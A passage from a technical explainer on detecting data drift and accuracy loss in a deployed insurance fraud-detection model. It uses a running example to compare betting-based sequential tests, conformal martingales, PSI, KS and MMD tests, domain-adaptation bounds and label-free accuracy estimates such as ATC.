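| 0.09 | 6,900 | 1,400 | 530 |
| 0.27 | wealth shrinks | 800 | 220 |
| 0.62 | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks | 160 |
| 1 | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks | 220 |

These figures come from average growth, and chance will make individual waits much shorter or longer. The 6,900 outcomes for the windscreen fraud are close to the 7,140 that a single conventional test needed to tell 14% from 13%. Collecting that many takes nearly a year with audits, but only about a week with ordinary outcomes once the first 30 days have passed. For a jump to 20%, the audits detect the change much sooner. The insurer should therefore run a test on each stream, raising both thresholds to 40 euros to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

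Larger rises are quicker to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay depends inversely on the rise in loss. The betting test's delay is inversely proportional to the stake times the excess over the limit (Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case bound of this form). The best stake is roughly proportional to the excess, so halving the excess makes the delay about four times as long.

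In practice nobody knows the new error rate in advance. Timans and colleagues set the stake from past outcomes:

λ = (μ − ε)/(σ² + (μ − ε)²)

Here ε is the limit, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the losses so far. The stake is kept between 0 and 0.5/ε. The insurer's stake would be 0.42 at an observed error rate of 20% and zero at 10%, so the gambler doesn't bet, and loses nothing, while the model is doing well.

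However, this creates a different delay. If the gambler averages over 2,000 old outcomes at 10% and the rate jumps to 20%, it takes about 860 new outcomes to lift the average above 13%, the point at which she starts to bet. Averaging over the last 50 outcomes would cut this to about 15. But a short window also reacts to chance, and Timans and colleagues warn that cutting off old observations can increase false alarms.

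They tested the method on three kinds of change. In one experiment, a detector had to recognise images from outside its training set, and the share of these images rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. The others used satellite photographs from years after the training period and sensor readings from a ship's turbine as it wore out. They set the limit at a 10% loss rate and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm. A plain running average followed the true loss closely but raised too many false alarms. Betting was slower than the running average but the fastest of the methods that kept the false-alarm guarantee.

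The experiments also ran a separate bet for every possible decision threshold. An insurer could do the same for the score at which it flags a claim, and might find that a different threshold still meets the 13% limit when the current one doesn't. But the 5% guarantee holds for each threshold separately, so it doesn't apply to one chosen because it looked best among many.

### When the baseline is uncertain

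The bet against 13% suits a fixed floor of 87% accuracy. To detect a 3-point rise above the validation error rate instead, the insurer can compare the two confidence bounds of Podkopaev and Ramdas described earlier. It can compute the lower bound, which applies to current data, by betting against every possible error rate at once. The lowest rate whose bet hasn't yet reached 1/α is a lower bound on the true rate, and it remains valid however often the insurer checks. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses detected harmful shifts sooner than Hoeffding's, and the betting bounds did best.

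Their tests on images show how well the method ignores harmless changes. They trained a small neural network on clean pictures of handwritten digits, then fed it blurred, shifted and scribbled-on digits in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest change to a human eye. In a second test, which added fog to colour photographs, only the thickest fog consistently harmed performance. A monitor that raised an alarm for any visible change would have raised false alarms in most of these cases.

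The method requires bounded losses and independent cases. The betting bounds also require the average loss to stay constant. For data that keep drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use another kind of bound, which holds for the average loss over the whole period. As in the earlier example of the insurer's windscreen, that average can take a very long time to reflect a change.

### Changes that come late

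A related weakness of a fixed stake is that the gambler loses money while the model works well and has to win it back once errors rise. Suppose she uses a stake of 0.62, the best for a 20% error rate, and the model's error rate is 10% for the first 100 days of audits, or 2,000 outcomes. Her wealth shrinks by about 3% per outcome, to about 10⁻²⁸ euros. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, she needs about 3,400 outcomes to get back to 1 euro and another 160 to reach 20 euros.

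In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) found the same decay in their own bets. In simulations with no change, the median wealth after a million observations was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. Their remedy amounts to letting a new gambler start with 1 euro at every step. If the original gambler has wealth Sₙ at step n, the gambler who started at step i has Sₙ/Sᵢ. The betting version of CUSUM raises an alarm when the richest gambler's wealth reaches a threshold c, while the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure raises one when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches c.

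Restarting weakens the guarantee, because with endless new gamblers a false alarm will eventually come. The insurer instead controls the average time until it does, which is at least c steps. If a new gambler starts each morning and the insurer sets c = 365, false alarms will come at least a year apart on average. With a stake of 0.62, a jump to 20% then takes about 310 outcomes, or 16 days of audits, to detect, regardless of how long the model had been working well. That seems a better tradeoff for a system meant to run for years.

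The daily restarts that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe similarly guarantee an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, where δ is the false-alarm level of each test. At the 5% level common in ordinary tests, the guaranteed average is only 20 steps, so an insurer using it could get a false alarm about every three weeks.

### Testing for any change at all

The older forms of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts need strong assumptions about the data both before and after the change, as *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out. For zeros and ones, these amount to two error rates. For claims with dozens of fields, they would be two whole distributions. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by betting on ranks. ("Martingale" is the mathematical name for wealth in a fair game.)

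The monitor first gives each new case a score for how well it fits the model, such as the probability the model gave the true outcome. A false windscreen bill that the model rated 98% likely to be honest scores 0.02. The monitor then ranks the score among all those so far. If 5% of them are lower, the case has a conformal p-value of 0.05. As long as the order of the cases carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Finally, a gambler bets that they are not. A bet on small p-values multiplies her wealth by 1.5 − p, or 1.45 for a p-value of 0.05.

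Vovk and colleagues divide the initial wealth equally between betting on small values, betting on large values and not betting. At every step, they move 1% of the wealth between these strategies so that none is left with almost nothing. If an alarm is raised when the total wealth reaches 100 times its initial value, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

They tested this on models that predict wine quality from chemical measurements. The models learned from white wines, and the test data switched to red. With a signed error (actual minus predicted quality) as the score, the median delay before an alarm was 55 wines for a neural network and 70 for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Dropping the sign raised the random forest's delay to 222. For a third model, a support vector machine, the median delay with the unsigned score was 720 wines, and at least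 a quarter of the runs raised no alarm within the 1,000 red wines. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score, but with a poorly chosen one the test can detect a shift very late or miss it.

In some runs the wealth eventually stopped growing. The ranking includes the new cases, so red wines no longer looked unusual once enough of them had arrived. An alarm threshold set too high might therefore never be reached.

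The bigger problem for the insurer is that conformal martingales test for change, which may be harmless or even welcome. If the fraud rate halves, the model's accuracy rises to 92.5%, but the cases are no longer exchangeable, so the martingale's wealth may grow enough to trigger an alarm.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces unnecessary alarms by weighting the old cases. When home claims rise from 20% to 60% of the total, every old home claim gets a weight of 3 and every old car claim 0.5, so that the old data match the new mix. In practice, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones estimates the weights. A second martingale, computed from the inputs alone, determines when the weighting begins. If the weights are right and the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged, the weighted p-values are again evenly spread. An alarm therefore points to concept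 shift or to inputs so unfamiliar that weighting can't correct for them.

In one test, on data from a survey of medical spending, the mix of people was changed after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals (ranges meant to contain 90% of the true values) still contained that share after the change. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one did not.

For concept shift, they report average delays of 116, 190 and 173 cases on three datasets, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas at the same 1% false-alarm level. But the slower test has to establish that the loss has risen above an uncertain baseline, while the faster one only needs evidence of some change. When both methods used restarts, with an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms, the delays were 102, 156 and 143 cases, compared with 111, 154 and 193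 for the Podkopaev and Ramdas test, which left no advantage on the second dataset.

Weighting can also hide a drop in accuracy that matters. After the insurer takes over the rival's home policies, accuracy falls to 86%, below its floor of 87%. But home claims look the same as before and the model is as accurate on them as it was, so a weighted martingale would probably raise no alarm. Prediction intervals can widen for harder cases, whereas the insurer's model can only output yes or no. An insurer that uses weighting therefore still needs to test its error rate directly.

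Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the weighted p-values are always independent when the assumed shift is right, but Prinster and colleagues have since found a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem also requires that a new case not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases they were. Prinster and colleagues say that the practical method and the experiments are unaffected because the situation they test for satisfies this condition.

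### Getting more from 20 audits a day

While the auditors check 20 claims, another 980 arrive whose true outcomes nobody will know for a month. Zhang and colleagues predict the missing outcomes with a second model, then use the audited claims to correct the predictions.

Suppose the second model's guesses imply that the insurer's model is wrong on 12% of the 980 unaudited claims. On the 20 audited claims, the guesses imply 2 errors, or 10%, but the auditors find 3, or 15%. The guesses therefore underestimated the error rate on the audited claims by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the unaudited claims is 12% + 5% = 17%. This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, provided the audited claims are chosen at random. A good second model makes the estimate less noisy, which tightens the confidence bound and triggers the alarm earlier.

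The method also adjusts the weight given to the guesses. If they have recently been of little use in locating the real errors, their weight falls towards zero and the monitor relies almost entirely on the audits. The method sets the weight using only earlier data, because choosing it after seeing the day's outcomes could bias the result.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In an experiment with increasingly noisy photographs, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled cases did so at about step 800. In a second experiment, a language model began to receive questions it couldn't answer, and the risk passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labelled-only monitor at about step 530. These alarm times include the adjustment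 of the weight. In a comparison on the second task, the adjustment made the alarm 11 to 21 steps earlier, depending on which of five models supplied the guesses. With the strongest of the five, the alarm came at step 450.

The extra 15 cases per step cut the delay by about a fifth in the first experiment and an eighth in the second, or nearly a third with the strongest model. Zhang and colleagues accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than most operators would want, and a stricter limit would lengthen all of these delays. Their monitor tracks the average risk since the start, so it too becomes slower to detect a problem the longer the model has been working well.

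A second model would probably gain almost nothing on the windscreen fraud. The false bills look like honest ones, so a model that reads the same forms would pass them too. The evidence would have to come from the one windscreen claim a day that the auditors happen to pick.

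## Comparing new inputs with the training data

The insurer waits 30 days for most outcomes but has every claim form on the day the claim arrives. It can compare each day's 1,000 forms with its reference data, here the claims in the training set, and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. This comparison needs no auditors and can reveal a currency fault or a takeover on the first day, though not the windscreen fraud.

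### One feature at a time

The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where the wait for outcomes is even longer. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts whether customers will default within 12 months. The bank can't check those predictions until the 12 months are over, so in the meantime it compares its current customers with those in the training data.

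To compute PSI for one feature, the insurer divides the feature's range into bins. If qⱼ is the share of reference claims in bin j and pⱼ is the share of new claims, then

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

No term in the population stability index (PSI) can be negative, so a rise in one bin never cancels a fall in another. PSI is 0 when each bin holds the same share of both datasets, and has no upper limit. It is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

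Suppose the insurer divides claim amounts into ten bins that each hold 10% of the reference claims. The share in the lowest bin then falls to 2% and the share in the highest rises to 18%. PSI is −0.08 × ln(0.2) + 0.08 × ln(1.8) = 0.18.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, who treated a PSI below 0.10 as harmless and one above 0.25 as a possible reason to rebuild the model. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2, and the shift in claim amounts would fall just short of that.

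Software has to handle empty bins separately because the logarithm of zero is infinite. If the currency fault put every claim in the top bin, PSI would be 2.1 in software that skips empty bins and 8.3 in software that gives each one a share of 0.0001. Either value would set off an alarm, but with small samples, whether there is an alarm can depend on how the software treats empty bins.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every value z, it takes the share of claims at or below z in each sample, F_ref(z) and F_new(z), and finds the largest gap between them:

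D = max over z of |F_new(z) − F_ref(z)|

D runs from 0 to 1. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. With n new and m reference claims, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). In the example, D is 0.08. With a very large reference sample, the threshold is 0.043 for a day's 1,000 claims and 0.19 for 50 claims, so the insurer would detect the shift with 1,000 claims and probably miss it with 50.

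### All features at once

The relationship between features can change while the distribution of each feature stays the same. Suppose half of all claims come from new customers and half of all claims arrive at weekends, and the two are unrelated. Later, all the new customers file at weekends and all the others on weekdays. Both shares are still one half, so PSI and D are zero for each feature. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of monitoring methods, lists the failure to detect correlations as a drawback of testing features separately.

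Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole claims. It uses a kernel, a function that gives 1 for two identical claims and a value near 0 for two very different ones. A common choice is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), where σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. MMD then compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between samples:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

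In the weekend example, let the kernel rate the similarity of two claims as 1 if they match on both features, 0.5 if they match on one and 0.25 if they match on neither. The average similarity is 0.5625 among old claims, 0.625 among new ones and 0.5625 between old and new, so MMD² = 0.5625 + 0.625 − 1.125 = 0.0625, compared with 0 if nothing had changed.

To check whether such a value could be due to chance, the insurer pools the old and new claims, splits them at random many times and recomputes MMD for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. The calculation is slow for large samples because it compares every pair of claims, about 2 million pairs for 1,000 old and 1,000 new claims.

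The insurer can also train a classifier to tell old claims from new ones. It labels old claims 0 and new claims 1, trains the classifier on half of them and measures accuracy on the other half. With equal numbers of old and new claims, accuracy should be about 50% if nothing has changed. If 1,000 claims are held out for testing, accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

The best accuracy such a classifier can reach is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. This limit is 90% for the phone app, whose share of claims rose from 10% to 90%. It is 70% for the takeover and 50% for the windscreen fraud, which is no better than guessing. The classifier also ranks the claims by how new they look, so an investigator can start with the highest-ranked ones. However, the insurer has to train a new classifier for every comparison. *Automatic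 dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) leaves this method out for that reason and uses MMD and tests on the model's outputs.

### *Failing Loudly* and later comparisons

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these methods on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The researchers added noise, rotated and enlarged images, removed examples of one class, and made adversarial changes (small alterations designed to fool a model). Each change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the eligible images. They counted how often each method detected the shift at the 5% significance level with 10 to 10,000 new images.

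Most of the methods first reduced each image to a few numbers, such as the probabilities the image classifier gave to the ten classes.

| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-square on the model's predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
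| Classifier telling old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

The test on the output probabilities did best overall. It suits the insurer, which already computes a score for every claim. If the fraud rate doubles to 40%, the model will flag about 310 claims a day instead of 180, while chance moves the daily count by only about 12. The switch to the phone app doesn't change the scores, so it correctly causes no alarm.

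But the scores don't show whether accuracy has risen or fallen. If the fraud rate halves, the number of flagged claims drops to 115 and the same test raises an alarm, although the model has become more accurate. The insurer should also compare the whole distribution of scores, because the average can hide a shift. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how two features can move in opposite directions and leave the average predicted risk unchanged.

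These methods have a more serious limit when the shift comes from fraud. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a shift can leave the reduced data unchanged, but they think this is unlikely unless someone is trying to cause it, and they don't offer their methods as a defence against adversaries. The garages submitting false bills are adversaries, and those bills get the same scores as honest ones.

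Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall. Even the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits differed. The sixes leaned slightly to the right in the training set, and a KS test gave p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but this didn't reduce accuracy either.

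To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest getting true outcomes for the cases that the old-versus-new classifier labels as new with the highest confidence. In the phone app example, auditors would check claims filed through the app and find the model as accurate as before. This requires far fewer outcomes than labelling every case, but the most unusual claims may be harder than the rest, so auditors can't use their error rate as an estimate of the overall rate.

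Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of this comparison and came within 3 to 5 percentage points of the original detection rates on average. They also tested artificial data in which only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, a case the original had left out. Tests on single inputs missed the change in four of five families of data, and in the fifth they detected an error in the program that generated the data. MMD detected the change in all five, but it had been given the outcomes along with the inputs, and no test could have found the change from the inputs alone.

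Pullu and colleagues' largest experiment used 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They invented an outcome for each row and changed some of the outcomes partway through. A feature-by-feature KS test raised an alarm at all 50 points they checked, both before and after the change. Each test compared only 20,000 new rows with 10,000 old ones, so the size of the full dataset does not explain the alarms. They attribute the alarms to two columns of identification numbers, combined with old and new samples taken from different parts of the data. These columns gave a KS statistic of D ≈ 0.20, about ten times the significance threshold, while the invented change gave only 0.06. They have not yet separated the effect of the columns from that of the sampling. Even so, the insurer would be wise to leave out claim numbers, which rise every day even if the claims themselves don't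 change.

A faster approximation of MMD did much better. When the change altered 5% to 10% of the outcomes, the test detected it at 80% of the affected points and raised false alarms at 3% of the others. It detected nothing when the change altered less than 0.6% of the outcomes. These figures come from a single run of each scenario, and some of the data used to calculate the false-alarm rate was also used to set the threshold.

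### Too few rows

PSI is rarely zero even when the distribution hasn't changed, because a small sample rarely matches the reference shares exactly. With B bins, n new rows and a very large reference sample, n × PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of B − 1. A ten-bin feature therefore has an expected PSI of about 9/n.

Even without any shift, the insurer's 50 windscreen claims a day therefore have an expected PSI of 0.18 on any ten-bin feature, close to the usual threshold of 0.2. The real shift in claim amounts described above has the same PSI. For all 1,000 daily claims, the expected PSI without a shift is only 0.009.

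Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that people used the customary thresholds without reference to error rates. Potgieter and colleagues estimated some of those rates by simulation. With ten equal bins and no shift, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of 50-row samples, 0.9% of 100-row samples and no 200-row samples. For a simulated moderate shift with a true PSI of 0.1, the chance of reaching 0.25 was 55% at 50 rows and 0.03% at 500, so most of the alarms in the small samples came from noise.

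A small reference sample also adds noise. With m reference rows, the expected PSI becomes 9 × (1/n + 1/m), or 0.36 when the insurer compares 50 claims with 50 others. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) reports simulations with equal sample sizes in which treating the reference shares as exact raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%. The chi-square approximation gives roughly the same rate for five bins and 49% for ten.

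Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms over simulated 30-day months of daily monitoring. He drew each day's batch at random from a census dataset with 14 features, so there was no shift to detect. He repeated each month five times and used a PSI threshold of 0.2.

| Rows per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
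| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

The result at 50 rows matches the theory. The PSI of a single ten-bin feature should exceed 0.2 on about 35% of days, so with 14 such features an alarm is almost certain every day. But at 200 rows the chance for each feature should be about 1 in 130,000, so alarms on 1.6 days in 30 are far more than expected. Rare or empty bins may be responsible, since the approximation fails when a bin should hold only a few rows. Singh's advice to use PSI only above about 200 rows is only a rough guide, because the safe number depends on the bins.

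His results for the other tests are harder to accept. He reports KS alarms on at most 0.4 days in 30 at every batch size. If he had tested 14 independent features a day at the 5% level and counted a day if any was significant, he should have seen alarms on about 15. He gives the Bonferroni-corrected level as 0.007, which is 0.05/7, but for 14 features it should be 0.05/14, or 0.0036. The corrected and uncorrected false-alarm counts are identical at every batch size, although he writes that the correction reduced false alarms substantially.

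Every row in the tables may have used the stricter 0.7% level, which would explain the false alarm counts. MMD raised 9 false alarms in 1,500 simulated days, counting all batch sizes and repetitions. It makes one test a day for all the features together, so it should have raised about 75 at the 5% level and about 11 at 0.7%. KS raised 11, which would also fit the 0.7% level if the software corrected for the number of features. The KS detector in Alibi Detect, one of the libraries that Singh lists, does this by default.

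If so, the tables show only that a strict threshold produces few false alarms, not that KS is inherently less prone to them than PSI. KS still had some power to detect shift. When Singh gradually raised everyone's age by 20 years, KS detected the shift on 90% of the affected days at 200 rows a day, compared with 84% for PSI and 46% for a classifier.

MMD never detected the shift. He blames the default kernel settings, but the scale of the data probably contributed too. The dataset includes a census weight with values in the hundreds of thousands, and he lists no rescaling step. Without rescaling, a 20-year age difference would hardly change the distance between two people.

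### Too many rows

Calibrating the threshold to the sample size fixes the false alarms, but with enough rows, a shift too small to matter becomes statistically significant. The 5% threshold for D falls from 0.043 with 1,000 new claims to 0.008 with 30,000 and 0.0014 with a million. An insurer that pooled a month of claims would get an alarm if 1% of them moved from just below the median amount to just above it.

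Potgieter and colleagues give six examples with 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal risk categories. The KS test rejected stability at the 0.1% level in all six. In one of them, PSI was only 0.0025, and the largest change in any category's share of the total was from 5% to 4.45%. The examples favour KS somewhat because the counts in each one rise steadily from the lowest category to the highest, so small differences accumulate.

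They propose to test for a shift larger than a stated tolerance δ, instead of for any shift at all. Their statistic is

PRS = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²/qⱼ

and its threshold allows every category's share to move by up to δ. This follows the same reasoning as a tolerance for lost accuracy.

The tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 rows and 20 categories, it is 0.15 percentage points, which makes their threshold for rebuilding the model almost the same as an ordinary chi-square test's at the 0.1% level. The insurer would do better to choose its own fixed tolerance, δ. With ten equal bins, a tolerance of 2 points per bin and 1,000 claims a day, the 5% threshold for PRS is about 0.073, compared with 0.017 for a test for any change at all. The shift in claim amounts has a PRS of 0.128, so it would still trigger an alarm.

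Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest reporting the size of a shift with an interpretable measure, such as the overlap of the two distributions. Overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance, so the shift in claim amounts leaves an overlap of 92%. Unlike a p-value, overlap doesn't look worse just because the insurer has collected more claims. But a tolerance for overlap only sets how much change in the inputs is acceptable, and the insurer's main concern is accuracy.

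### What distance says about accuracy

The best-known theorem connecting the two is by Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It concerns yes-or-no decisions and a set H of possible models, such as all linear rules on the insurer's claim fields. For any model h in H,

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

The first term on the right is the model's error rate on the old data, 10% for the insurer.

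The distance d compares only the inputs. Half of d is the largest change, between the old and new data, in the share of cases on which any two models in H disagree. If H includes the rules "flag every claim filed by app" and "flag nothing", the switch to the app raises their disagreement from 10% of claims to 90%, so ½d is at least 0.8.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on old and new data that any single model in H could achieve. It is small if one model could do well on both, and large if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed too much for any one model to do so.

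Let h* be the model that achieves λ. The model h can be wrong on the new data only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement on the new data exceeds their disagreement on the old data by at most ½d. They can disagree on the old data only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most error_old(h) + error_old(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

| Change | Error before | ½d | Sum, before adding λ | Actual error after |
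|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims move to the phone app | 10% | 80 points | 90% | 10% |
| Takeover of home policies | 10% | 40 points | 50% | 14% |
| Windscreen fraud | 10% | 0 | 10% | 14% |

Using the sum to trigger an alarm would mislead the insurer here, because it is highest for the harmless change and stays the same for the fraud. The theorem still holds because λ accounts for the error that the sum misses. But computing λ requires true outcomes from the new conditions, and an insurer with enough of those could measure its model's error rate directly.

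The other terms are hard to use too. A low enough upper bound can show that a model is safe, but a high one is not evidence of harm. The distance also depends on H. If H contains only models that ignore how a claim was filed, the switch to the app has a distance of zero. That is an advantage over PSI, but someone has to know in advance which features don't matter.

Estimating d from samples loosens the bound further. For m old and m new inputs, Ben-David and colleagues add 4 × √((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong and v measures how flexible the models in H are. For linear rules on 30 fields, v is 31. With δ = 5% and a month of 30,000 claims in each sample, this term alone adds 60 percentage points to the bound.

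### Retraining whenever the inputs move

Distance can still be a useful trigger for retraining if input shifts and accuracy losses happen to coincide in a particular application. *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems* (Shikhman, 2026) tests such a trigger on four data streams. The method, which is motivated by physics, estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between recent and reference inputs and keeps a running average and standard deviation of the estimates. When the latest estimate is more than two standard deviations above the average, it retrains the model and replaces the reference data.

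The baseline was retraining at every step. The metric was log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the true outcome), where lower is better.

| Data | Log loss, retraining at every step | Log loss, retraining on alarm | Retrainings on alarm | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.559 | 0.561 | 30 | 15% |
| US stock-market fund | 0.698 | 0.702 | 90 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 68 | 2.7% |
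| Heartbeats (ECG) | 0.129 | 0.322 | 76 | 1.5% |

On three of the four streams, the trigger nearly matched or slightly beat constant retraining with a small fraction of the effort. On the fourth, heartbeats, its loss was 2.5 times that of constant retraining. Shikhman argues that heartbeat inputs vary so much with the patient and the recording that this variation hides the changes that matter for telling normal beats from abnormal ones. Inputs can also shift without reducing accuracy, as the features did in the fraud data discussed later.

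Two of the successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Both versions of the stock-market model had a higher log loss than a model that always predicts 50%, which scores ln 2 = 0.693. In the artificial data, the inputs and their relation to the outcomes were designed to change together, which favors a trigger based on inputs.

Shikhman also ran a model that was never retrained, but the summary of results for the four streams omits it and so doesn't show how much the triggered retraining helped. The alarms may not have been responding to shifts. If the divergence were only fluctuating at random around a steady level, a rule of two standard deviations would still trigger retraining at about 2% of steps, which is close to the rate on all three real streams. Retraining on a fixed schedule, every 50 steps, might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

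## Estimating accuracy when no true outcomes are available

Comparing inputs shows how much the claims have changed, but the insurer wants to know how often its model is now wrong. Several methods try to estimate this error rate on the day the claims arrive, using only the new claim forms, the model's scores for them, and old claims with known outcomes. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2018 and 2024 and tested them mainly on image classifiers.

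### Three estimates from the model's confidence

A model's confidence in a decision is the probability it gives to the answer it chose. If it puts the chance of fraud at 30% and passes the claim, its confidence is 70%. When a model is calibrated, 70% of the decisions it makes with 70% confidence are right, so its mean confidence equals its accuracy. The simplest estimate of accuracy is therefore the mean confidence on the new claims, called average confidence.

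Neural networks are often overconfident, which makes this estimate too high. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method called difference of confidences, which estimates accuracy as the validation accuracy minus the fall in mean confidence since validation.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy as the share of new claims on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. If the model was right on 1,800 of 2,000 validation claims, ATC sets the threshold so that its confidence exceeds it on exactly 1,800 of them, though not necessarily the ones it got right.

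Suppose the insurer's model was 90% accurate on validation data, with a mean confidence of 94%. On today's 1,000 claims, the mean confidence is 90%, and 84% of the claims score above the ATC threshold.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy | Correct only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | mean confidence today | 90% | the model is calibrated on the new claims |
| Difference of confidences | 90% − (94% − 90%) | 86% | the model is still overconfident by 4 points |
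| ATC | share above the threshold | 84% | the share of claims below the threshold still equals the share of errors |

With 1,000 claims, chance moves the ATC estimate by only about one percentage point, so the three estimates differ mainly because the methods make different assumptions. The choice of method matters because the insurer requires at least 87% accuracy. Average confidence gives no sign of a problem, but the other two methods put the model's accuracy below that minimum.

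Garg and colleagues proved that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simple artificial case. The model in this case relies partly on a feature that usually points to the right answer but sometimes points to the wrong one. All of its errors and low-confidence predictions occur on examples where the feature points to the wrong answer. If such examples become twice as common, errors and low-confidence predictions both double, so their numbers still match. But if the model's other evidence also becomes weaker, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

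### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Suppose tomorrow's claim forms have the same distribution as the validation claims, but every outcome flips, so claims that would have been honest are fraudulent and vice versa. The model still classifies the forms the same way, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 10%.

The claim forms, the scores and the mean confidence are the same as before, and so is any statistic the insurer can compute by combining them with the old data. Any estimate of accuracy must therefore be the same whether or not the outcomes have flipped, and in one of the two cases it is wrong by at least 40 points. Similarly, an alarm that sounds on 5% of days when nothing has changed also sounds on only 5% of days when the model is wrong nine times out of ten. Collecting more claim forms would not improve the estimate or the alarm.

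The windscreen fraud is a milder version of this example, so every method in this section would keep estimating 90% accuracy when the true accuracy is 86%.

Garg and colleagues proved that the accuracy of an arbitrary model on new data can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift determine P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. Knowing P(Y|X) is also enough to build the best possible model, which always predicts the most likely outcome. Estimating an arbitrary model's accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best model.

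### When the kind of shift is known

One way to determine P(Y|X) is to assume that it hasn't changed, which is covariate shift. The insurer can then use importance weighting, which gives each old claim the weight P_new(X)/P_old(X) and computes the model's accuracy on the weighted claims. With the weights given earlier for the takeover of the rival's home policies (3 for home claims and 0.5 for car claims), the estimate is

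0.2 × 3 × 82% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 92% = 86%

This is the true accuracy after the takeover, and the insurer could have computed it on the first day. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 2,000 validation claims now carry only as much information as about 1,000 equally weighted ones. The method also needs old examples of every kind of new claim. If the rival had insured boats too, the insurer could not have estimated the model's accuracy on boat claims by reweighting car and home claims.

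For label shift, Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola published a correction in 2018. It uses the model's confusion matrix, the table of how often the model gives each answer for each true outcome. At validation, the insurer's model flagged 70% of frauds and 5% of honest claims. If it now flags 31% of all claims, the new fraud rate π must satisfy

0.70π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.31, so π = (0.31 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 40%

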